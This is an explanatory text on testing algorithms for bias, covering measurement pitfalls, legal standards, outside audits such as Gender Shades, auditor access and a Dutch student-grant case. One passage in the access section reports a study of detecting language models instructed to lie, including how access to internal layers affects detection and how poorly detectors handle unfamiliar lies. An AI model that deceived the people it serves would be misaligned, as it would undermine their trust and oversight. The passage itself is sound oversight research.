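Sometimes the target is reasonable but is measured with flawed records. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that policing algorithms predict the crime that police have recorded, which also reflects how closely police watch different groups. Hiring algorithms predict earlier hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may be biased by race and sex.

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 20% of the claims in both groups contain an overpayment. Officials investigate half of group A's claims and a quarter of group B's, chosen at random, and find 100 overpayments in group A and 50 in group B. If the office records every other claim as correct, the base rates will appear to be 10% and 5%. A model trained on these records will predict twice the risk for group A, and it can appear perfectly calibrated when tested on the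 same records. The office could avoid this by investigating every claim, but few agencies would pay for that.

The COMPAS figures have the same weakness, because ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, both sides' calculations include that difference. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that neither calibration nor equalised odds prevents a model from preserving a bias already in the outcomes.

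Many of the people a tool assesses have no outcome to record. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the example of a lender, which may learn whether people repay only if it lends to them, and even then may have to wait years. Similarly, an employer that hires 100 of 10,000 applicants will never know how the other 9,900 would have performed, so it cannot calculate the tool's false negative rate, even though false negatives are the errors applicants care about most. It can calculate selection rates, which require no outcomes, but equal selection rates do not show that the tool chose the right people from either group.

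### Choosing which result to report

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate models, none of which is fair, and each has a 10% chance of passing a fairness test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. Models trained on the same data tend to resemble each other, which usually lowers this figure, but the developer can still publish a model that passes and leave out the rest.

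Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, demonstrated the problem with mortgage data from Boston. They used Fairlearn to train four types of model to select men and women at similar rates, and repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the worst on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the selection rates for men and women, about twice that of the other types. On its best division, the gap was 6.7 points and logistic regression looked like the fairest of the four. A developer who tested the models on that division alone could have chosen logistic regression in good faith.

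The paper recommends that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Testing on several splits of the data would also have shown that this result was due to luck.

A developer can search for a favourable fairness metric as well as a favourable model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes trying different metrics until one gives a good result from keeping the same metric and adding or dropping protected groups. It describes Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as arguably the most famous case. That seems harsh, because there are reasonable arguments for predictive parity, but an outsider who sees only the favourable figure cannot tell whether the metric was chosen on principle or because it gave a good result.

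### Groups too small to measure

Averages for large groups can hide unequal treatment of smaller ones. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 400 applicants as follows.

| | Applicants | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Older men | 100 | 50 |
| Older women | 100 | 30 |
| Younger men | 100 | 30 |
| Younger women | 100 | 50 |

The tool shortlists 40% of men and 40% of women, and the same share of older and younger applicants, so its impact ratio is a perfect 1 for both sex and age. Yet it shortlists older women at only 60% of the rate for older men.

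Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each group for a reliable comparison. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status make 60 combinations, so 400 applicants would average fewer than seven per combination. An auditor who checked all 60 would find some alarming ratios by chance, even if the tool treated every group equally. Some comparisons are impossible because the organisation has no data on race or disability.

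Ferrara calculates the smallest gap a test could detect in a group of a given size, and calls the range where the data are insufficient a "no-power zone". An auditor who finds no disparity for a group in this zone has learned very little, and a report that counts the group as passing is misleading.

Opposite biases can also cancel out within one group. A tool might give women too much credit for one qualification and too little for another, and still shortlist them at the same rate as men. Ferrara's thesis proposes detecting this by training a second model to predict each person's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently even though their shortlisting rates match.

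### From the model to the institution

A toolkit tests a model's predictions, but the effect on people depends on how an institution uses those predictions. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they consider a model apart from its surroundings. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) briefly defines them.

The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A benefits tool may flag two groups' claims with equal accuracy while officials question one group more harshly. Adding a human reviewer may not help. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares research in software engineering and the human sciences, notes that superficial human involvement may leave deeper problems unsolved.

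Developers fall into the *portability trap* when they reuse a model in a setting where it no longer works as intended. *D-Hacking* reports a test of models trained on one area of Boston and applied to another. For logistic regression, the gap between men and women grew from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points, although overall accuracy rose. Moving from past records to live cases can have a similar effect, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a welfare model it had adjusted for fairness.

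Introducing a tool can also change how people work, a problem known as the *ripple effect trap*. For example, officials may stop looking carefully at claims the tool has not flagged. A test on records from before the tool was introduced cannot detect such changes.

The *formalism trap* is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. A claimant may also want to know why they are being investigated and have a chance to respond, and a table of predictions doesn't show whether they got either. The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. If most overpayments result from a confusing form, the office would do better to rewrite the form than to build a fairer model for catching people who misunderstood it.

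ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further and argues that audits can do harm by making a system look legitimate. Once an organisation has a favourable report, it can claim that it took proper care, and regulators may see no need to investigate. This is plausible, especially when the organisation pays for the audit and picks the metrics. But the argument concerns how organisations use audits, and the health study shows that measurement can do more than protect the powerful. Its researchers tested the scores against a measure the manufacturer had not chosen, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The manufacturer then began working on a repair.

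### From a score to a legal finding

A fairness metric does not determine whether a system is lawful either. As Cen and colleagues explain, US courts generally decide disparate impact cases in three steps. First, the plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a neutral-looking practice affects a protected group unequally. A bad impact ratio completes only this step. Next, the defendant can show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the defendant shows this, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendant could have used a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning a practice that would serve the same purpose with less unequal effects and without undue hardship.

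The way a developer achieves a good ratio can create legal problems. Loftus and colleagues point out that demographic parity may require treating similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes prohibits. A developer who gives men and women separate cut-offs might improve the score but face a claim of intentional discrimination.

Machine learning has made the third step more important. Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people (*model multiplicity*). Some of these models will have less unequal effects than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and Kim, 2024) argues that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, and concludes that a company can hardly call its own model necessary if it could have found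 such a model with reasonable effort.

Such a model probably exists, but it can be hard to find. Laufer and colleagues prove that the search is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to prevent it in practice. In their experiments, randomly generated alternative models sometimes had less disparity on new data and performed just as well.

Laufer and colleagues also show why a court cannot identify a better model from its metrics alone. A rule could memorise the correct answers for everyone in the developer's old data and select every new applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity among the new applicants, but would be useless to the company. Excluding such a rule requires judging whether a model will work on people it has not seen, so they propose a standard of reasonableness instead of a purely numerical test.

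A plaintiff may also struggle to build a better model, because the developer usually has the computing power and can refuse to share its model and data as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, measures how accuracy trades off against equal selection rates, and extrapolates to a model as large as the one in dispute. The developer would still have to disclose a small sample of its training data, the model's approximate size and the amount of data used to train it. So far the researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data.

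A company searching for a less discriminatory model needs to know when it can stop. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who keeps retraining a model from different random starting points. Their procedure calculates an upper limit on the improvement that further retraining is likely to bring. The developer could present this limit to a court as evidence of good faith. They tested the procedure on real credit and housing data.

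This would be much better evidence than a single favourable score, because the company would have to account for the alternatives it tried. But the limit applies only to the kind of retraining the company did. In the health study, the manufacturer could have obtained such a certificate by retraining its cost model thousands of times, without trying the change that helped most, which was to stop predicting cost alone.

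## Testing a system without its owner's help

Companies rarely give outsiders their models, error counts or test data. But journalists, academics and campaigners can gather evidence by sending a system invented cases, collecting what it shows to real users, or asking a public agency for its records. Sending cases requires only *black-box access*, the ability to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs.

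### Matched inputs

Testing with matched inputs began during the US civil rights movement, when new laws had banned racial discrimination in housing and jobs but not everyone obeyed them. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors sent actors of different races to ask about the same kinds of homes, following the same script and reporting similar incomes. On average, landlords rejected Black actors more often and quoted them higher rents.

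Researchers also tested employers for discrimination by post. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two equally good CVs, one from "Emily" and one from "Lakisha". The researchers toss a coin to decide which employer receives which CV, so if the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the name must be the reason. Tests with actors provide weaker evidence, because two people always differ in more than race, and an actor who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it.

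Software is easier to test than an employer. A recruiter who received the same CV twice under different names would become suspicious, but a tester can submit both versions to a model and compare the answers. If the model's answers vary between attempts, as language models' answers often do, the tester has to submit each version several times.

Testing with matched inputs can prove that a system responds to a trait, but it is a poor way to estimate how many real people are disadvantaged. Invented applicants may not resemble real ones, and a name may suggest social class as well as race.

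These tests also raise ethical problems, because they waste people's time and cannot work if those people know about them. Sandvig and colleagues argue that this is acceptable only when the question is important enough. In 2001, a Columbia business professor sent restaurants a false complaint of food poisoning to study their customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Testing software wastes less time, unless the invented applications reach a human recruiter.

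### Test accounts, donated data and scraping

Sandvig and colleagues proposed extending these methods to online platforms, which often show different things to different users. A tester can write a program, called a *sock puppet*, that poses as a user. The tester might create accounts for a 25-year-old man and a 60-year-old man with the same CV, then record which jobs a job site recommends to each. Because testers control what the accounts do, they can fairly easily work out what causes a difference. But new accounts lack the years of activity that a platform may use to judge real people, and the platform may detect and block them.

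Researchers can instead ask real users to share what they see, for example through a browser extension that copies the advertisements on their screens. These data come from people with real histories. However, the volunteers may not be typical users, and they differ from each other in many ways. If women see fewer advertisements for engineering jobs than men, the platform may be using their sex, or it may be responding to what they have searched for.

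A *scraper* is a program that collects large numbers of web pages automatically. It is useful for studying what a site shows everyone, such as prices or rankings, but not how the site treats different people. Sometimes a few manual searches are enough to find a bias. According to Sandvig and colleagues, a researcher named Edelman found in 2010 that Google always put its own service, Google Health, first in results for health-related keywords. Google stopped doing this after the finding got some publicity. A bias that appeared in only some of the results would have taken far more searches to establish.

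Even a clear pattern may not show who is responsible for it. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google ads hinting at an arrest record appeared 25% more often with Black-sounding names than with white-sounding ones, according to lecture slides from Penn HCI, a university research group. The advertisers' wording, Google's system for choosing ads and earlier users' clicks could each have contributed.

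*Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) says that outside methods play a crucial role in detecting harm on social media, but finds that they have significant limitations and do not generalise well. For example, researchers can buy job advertisements on Facebook to see who receives them, but cannot use that method on a site that sells no advertising.

### Public records

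Public agencies often have to release records on request, but private employers usually do not. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through such a request. The scores belonged to real defendants, so reporters could check who was later arrested, which is impossible with invented cases. But they could not change one fact about a defendant and see how the score changed.

Some systems are almost impossible to test from outside. Police use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones, to detect gunfire. Geiger and colleagues report that the company resisted a full audit and that an external audit would have been dangerous and infeasible. A tester would have to fire guns in city streets to find out how often the system misses a gunshot.

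### Gender Shades

The best-known outside test examined software that labels a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to other developers as online services. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing benchmarks for this task.

Existing sets of test photographs contained too few people with darker skin. In two widely used sets, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers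 counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They judged each person's sex from names, titles and appearance.

The products misclassified the following shares of each group in April and May 2017.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

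The overall error rates were 6% for Microsoft, 10% for Face++ and 12% for IBM, so a company could have made its product look good by publishing only the average. Checking sex and skin type separately would also have hidden the worst results. IBM's error rate was 20% for all women and 22% for everyone with darker skin, but 35% for darker-skinned women.

Even if the African parliaments had supplied worse photographs, that could not fully explain the results. The researchers looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent and who included people with both lighter and darker skin. In this group, the products misclassified between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women.

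### What happened to the companies that were named

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, without company names, and published the names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the companies' latest products on the same photographs. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

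| | Named in the first study? | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies did so after about 190 days. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. None of the three companies' systems became noticeably less accurate for lighter-skinned men as a result.

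These results are good evidence that the named companies responded to the study. All three released updates within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced theirs. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos cannot show how much difference the publicity made. Nobody had tested those two companies' products in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as quickly. The comparison group is also small, and the first study had some effect on Kairos, which responded to it publicly.

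In a third test, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. By October 2019, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups in male-or-female classification was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon's gap on this task had been very large in the second study, which named the company, and had since almost disappeared, although the two studies used different photographs.

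Microsoft and Amazon did far worse at estimating age, which the earlier studies had not tested. Both were about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group they served best. The paper suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders test in public. This is plausible, but estimating age is a harder task, and Clarifai, which had never been audited, had a smaller gap of 11 points.

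The repairs may not work equally well on other faces either. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested commercial products on photographs of cricketers and found that the products still classified women less accurately than men. For players from richer countries, the gap ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++.

Publicity can therefore be an effective sanction, but conditions were unusually favourable in this case. The researchers could test competing products on the same photographs, the results were easy to understand, and customers could choose another supplier. A benefits claimant can't switch to a different benefits office, so a bad test result may have little effect on the office unless a court, a regulator or elected politicians act on it.

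Geiger and colleagues describe critics who did not want face analysis made more accurate, because they thought greater accuracy could strengthen police surveillance of minority neighbourhoods. Publishing error rates encourages companies to reduce errors, but it does not settle whether anyone should use the product.

### How many cases a test needs

The gaps in *Gender Shades* were so large that about 270 darker-skinned women were enough to reveal them. Smaller gaps require more cases. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size they care about. Statisticians call these a 5% significance level and 80% power. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

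n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 men and 385 women. If the tool shortlists 45% of women instead, the tester needs about 1,560 of each. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

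Tools that select few people are even harder to test. If a tool shortlists 5% of men and 4% of women, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the tester needs about 6,700 cases in each group to detect the difference.

Matched inputs can reduce these numbers considerably. Suppose the tester submits every CV under a man's name and a woman's name. The tool accepts both versions in 38% of pairs, only the man's in 12%, only the woman's in 2%, and rejects both in the rest. The selection rates are again 50% and 40%, but about 110 pairs are now enough. The applicants' qualifications no longer add noise to the comparison, because they are identical within each pair.

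### Checking results as they arrive

These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of cases in advance. Checking the results along the way and stopping as soon as the difference seems significant raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. A tester who checks ten times at regular intervals, using an ordinary 5% test each time, will wrongly flag about 19% of fair systems as unfair.

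A *sequential test* lets a tester check the results after every claim and still limit false alarms, because it requires stronger evidence before the tester can stop. Suppose an agency says its tool flags 20% of a group's claims, but a tester suspects the true figure is 30%. A flagged claim is 1.5 times as likely if the tester is right (30% divided by 20%), and an unflagged claim is 0.875 times as likely (70% divided by 80%). The tester starts at 1 and multiplies by the matching number after each claim. If the product reaches 16, as it would if the first seven claims are all flagged, the tester stops and rejects the agency's figure. If it falls to 0.21, the tester stops and accepts the figure. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% and the chance of missing a true rate of 30% at about 20%.

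*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a similar method to test whether the gap between two groups exceeds five percentage points. Many different gaps would count as a violation, so the test compares the best explanation of the data that involves a violation with the best explanation that doesn't. It uses the same limits of 16 and 0.21, but in this more complicated setting those limits no longer guarantee exact error rates.

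The researchers tried this on models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with a maximum of 4,000 queries and 20 runs per model. For one model, whose selection rates for men and women differed by 17 percentage points, the test found the violation every time, after an average of 191 queries. For another, with a gap of 9 points, the test needed 2,349 queries on average and reached no conclusion in a quarter of the runs. Using all 4,000 queries, by contrast, gave the right answer every time.

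Comparing miss rates was harder because only people who earned more than $50,000 counted. A model with a gap of 7.5 points violated the five-point limit, but the test was inconclusive in 80% of runs. A law that sets a strict limit should therefore specify what happens when an auditor cannot tell whether a system exceeds it.

The test needed fewer queries for some models when the auditor could see more than a yes or no. For the model with the 9-point gap in selection rates, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708 when the auditor could see the raw score from which the model calculated its prediction. But the extra information did not reliably help with miss rates. It also changed what the auditor was testing, since two groups can have different average scores and still receive the same share of positive decisions.

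### Choosing the most informative queries

Auditors can also use fewer queries by choosing them carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for language models that outsiders can reach only by sending them text. The auditor starts with a large collection of texts, each labelled with the right answer and the relevant group, and sends a small sample to the model.

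The auditor then trains two small models to imitate the answers received so far. The auditor trains one to show the most unfairness between the groups that is consistent with those answers, and the other to show the least. The true figure probably lies between the two. The auditor next sends the system the texts on which the two models disagree most, retrains both on the new answers, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

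The researchers measured how well a model ranked positive examples above negative ones in each group, and took the difference between the groups. In their first experiment, they trained a hate-speech detector to be biased and tested it using a collection of about 50,000 online comments. Their method estimated the difference to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while random sampling within each group took 5,956. In the second experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The method needed 340 queries to estimate the difference between men and women with the same precision, while random sampling needed 1,748.

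The saving was much smaller when a rough answer was enough. To get within 0.05 on the biographies, the method needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling needed 212. For roughly the first 100 queries, the method was less accurate than ordinary sampling. The repeated training takes time and requires expensive processors, so the method makes sense mainly when queries are costly or limited. Someone must also first label thousands of texts with the right answers and groups, which may be the hardest part for a small campaign organization.

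### Legal risks for researchers

Sock puppets and scrapers often break a site's terms of service, which commonly ban false identities and automated data collection. American researchers feared that this could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that punishes accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In 2016, Christian Sandvig and other researchers went to court over plans to test websites for discrimination. By 2020, the case concerned false profiles on employment sites. That year, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal district court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service was not by itself a crime under the Act. It dismissed the case because the Act did not prohibit the planned research.

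The Supreme Court then narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who was paid to search a licence-plate database. It ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. The court left open whether a contract can make something off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. In 2022, the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against their terms would not be enough for federal charges. The department can change this policy.

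Researchers still face other risks. A company can sue them for breach of contract. In 2022, LinkedIn won a ruling that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and using false profiles. A platform can also close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were collecting the political advertisements that volunteers saw.

A legal *safe harbour* would protect researchers who followed agreed rules from such claims. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes a plan to protect outside auditors by Deborah Raji, who co-wrote *Actionable Auditing*. A national incident-reporting system would help identify what to audit, and an independent board would certify auditors and set standards. Regulators would then arrange data access for certified auditors. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer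 protection agency, could run much of this.

Certifying auditors would make it harder for a company that harvests personal data to pose as one. But it could exclude the journalists and small groups who have the least money to defend a lawsuit. A safe harbour that depended on how people conducted a test, such as whether they protected users' privacy, would cover more of them, though companies would then have to trust people nobody had vetted.

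### Unknown settings and unexplained gaps

Outsiders can usually test only the version of a product that is available to them. An employer may use an older version, choose its own cut-off or combine the score with other tests, and these choices can change the results. When IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* test on its updated product, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Either figure could be relevant, depending on whether a customer ignores less confident answers, and the researchers could not know what customers did.

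Finding a disparity is also easier than explaining it. *Gender Shades* showed that the products failed most often on darker-skinned women, and many people blamed a lack of such women in the training data. But Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that skin colour might not be the direct cause, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. They could not check this because the companies had not disclosed what data they used.

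More data does not necessarily solve this problem, even when there is far more of it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million job applications that algorithms from a single vendor had screened for many employers. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, were for positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US standards. Several employers also rejected some of the same people more often than would be expected if each had assessed them separately, according to Stanford University (2026). The researchers did not yet know why the tools were biased. For instance, the vendor may have trained the tools on biased hiring records, or the tools may measure something that has little to do with the job. An employer would need to know the cause, because better records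 would fix only the first problem.

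## What an auditor needs: access, data and independence

Testing from outside can show that a hiring tool shortlists too few women, but often only the developer or the employer has the records that explain why. An auditor who can see those records can look for the cause, but other people also need a reason to trust the auditor's findings.

### What each kind of access can show

The table shows what an auditor of a hiring tool could learn from each kind of access.

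| Access | What the auditor sees | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The tool's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Does the score change if the name on a CV changes from a man's to a woman's? |
| Model internals | The model's parameters and the intermediate steps of its calculations | Which parts of a CV produce a low score? |
| Training data and documentation | The examples the model learned from, the developer's own tests and its design decisions | Did the developer train the tool on biased hiring decisions? |
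| Records of live decisions | Real applications, their scores and what the employer did with them | Whom did the employer reject, and did recruiters follow the scores? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Auditors can see how the model behaves from its answers instead of relying on the developer's description, which may be wrong. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and put fewer of the company's secrets at risk.

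*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access to models. An auditor who can see a model's internals can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and can study how it reaches its answers. Documentation and training data help the auditor aim tests at likely weaknesses. This is compatible with Cen and Alur's position, since the minimum access for every audit may be too little for many audits.

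An auditor with complete access to a model still cannot tell from it how an employer used the scores. Only the employer's records show that, and the developer may not have them.

Auditors often lack the access and data they need. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 17 of 43 auditors said they needed access to a system's outputs or decisions but didn't have it, and 18 said the same about reports of harm after launch. None of the companies' own auditors lacked data or technical access, but about half of the contractors and independent auditors did. These groups were very small, with only 11 independent auditors among the respondents.

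Companies have some good reasons to refuse auditors access. Model internals may be trade secrets, and records of live decisions contain personal information. Black-box access carries risks too, because people can use a model's answers to copy it or to extract some of its training data.

### How much access is enough

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could access, how many of the model's answers it received and how large the auditor was.

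In one task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 simple models with known gaps. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor was large enough to make use of them. Letting the auditor see inside the model reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points. This is expected because the gap depends only on the model's predictions. If a company refuses to reveal its model's internals, an auditor who only wants to measure such a gap can accept more queries instead.

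Access mattered more for detecting lies by language models. The researchers used transcripts in which four models either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. They scored each auditor by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Access to just the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with only the layer nearest the output and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

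Auditors trained on one kind of lie were poor at recognising others. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds, and in some cases more access or data made the result worse. A law that only required deep access would not have prevented this drop.

The study is a simulation, so its exact figures may not carry over to real audits. The simple models took only five numbers as input, and the charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes the auditors look better than they typically were. Still, the study is good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. It did not test whether auditors could find out why a gap exists.

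### Checking that the audit covers the system in use

A company may show an auditor a different system from the one it uses. Inspectors in other fields know this problem well. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, whose patients found them cleaner during inspection periods.

One way to check that the employer is using the model under audit is to sample live decisions. The auditor picks applications at random from the employer's records, runs them through the model and checks that the scores match those on record. If another version of the model made 1% of the decisions, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor would notice only if the two versions scored that application differently. The employer must also have kept complete records and let the auditor choose the sample. With a language model, the auditor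 has to compare several runs of each case, because the output can vary between runs.

The developer can also identify the audited version with a digital fingerprint, which is computed from the model's files and changes if they change. If the employer's software stores the fingerprint with every decision, the auditor can later check which decisions came from the audited version. Making the fingerprint takes very little computing, but the developer has to stop updating the model or accept that each update needs a new check. The fingerprint should also cover settings such as the cut-off, since changing the cut-off can alter who gets an interview without altering the model.

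Neither method helps much if the company interferes with the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested this by answering some of the auditor's queries with the output for a different but plausible input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Deeper access improved detection, because faking a whole set of internal calculations is harder than faking one answer. Access to the raw score raised the detection score by 0.08, access to the last layer added another 0.06, and access to the first layer added another 0.05.

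A *zero-knowledge proof* offers stronger protection. It is a cryptographic way to prove that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its contents. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, which commits it to that version. When it reports, for example, that the model shortlisted 42% of the women in a test set, it attaches a proof that the committed model produced this result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the developer's trade secrets or relying on its word.

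The method's main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The computation required grows with the model's size, so the method suits a small scoring model much better than a large language model. A proof also cannot show that the test set resembled real applicants, and it cannot show that the employer uses the committed model unless the company also produces proofs for live decisions.

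### The Dutch student-grant audit

An audit of DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, shows how much live records can add. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who had only pretended to move out. From 2012 to 2023 it used a few simple rules, not machine learning, to give recipients a risk score from 0 to 180. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents' address scored higher. Staff then reviewed students in order of score and chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

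Journalists reported in 2023 that these checks mainly hit students with a migration background. According to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, such students made up 97% of those in court cases over the checks, and DUO lost a quarter of the cases. DUO commissioned outside research, but nobody had hard figures on students' origins. Erasmus Magazine reported in *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) that early work relied on surnames.

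The national statistics office, which had data on where students and their parents were born, supplied the missing figures in May 2024. They covered more than 300,000 grant recipients from five different years. To protect privacy, the office released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld figures on groups of fewer than ten people. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used these totals to follow students through each stage of the process. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin for 2014, with the following results.

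| Stage | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| The rules rated the student high-risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The scoring rules were biased, but most of the disparity arose after they were applied. Even among students rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those of non-European background. An auditor with full access to the scoring rules but no records of staff selections would have missed this.

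The audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Their instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from home visits, but the auditors did not investigate how the bias arose at this stage.

The figures also imply that visits to students of non-European background found misuse more often. Algorithm Audit could not determine whether these students really broke the rules more often, because the random sample DUO had checked was too small and it could not examine whether inspectors treated students equally during visits. The auditors attributed the large number of violations found in this group mostly to excessive checking.

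Most auditors will not have a statistics office to help them, so Holstege and colleagues tried to find the bias without data on origin. Their software repeatedly divides students into clusters to find ones with very different shares of high-risk ratings. To avoid false alarms, it tests the differences on a fifth of the data, held out from the clustering.

For 2014, the software found three clusters, with 50%, 19% and 3% of students rated high-risk. The researchers used the official totals to estimate that 41%, 17% and 10% of the students in these clusters had a non-European background. The software had found the right group, but it formed the clusters from education, age and distance, the same three facts the rules used to calculate the score. It was therefore bound to find that the rules flagged vocational students who lived near their parents. Only the data on origin showed that this was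 ethnic discrimination. The researchers describe the tool as a starting point for human investigation.

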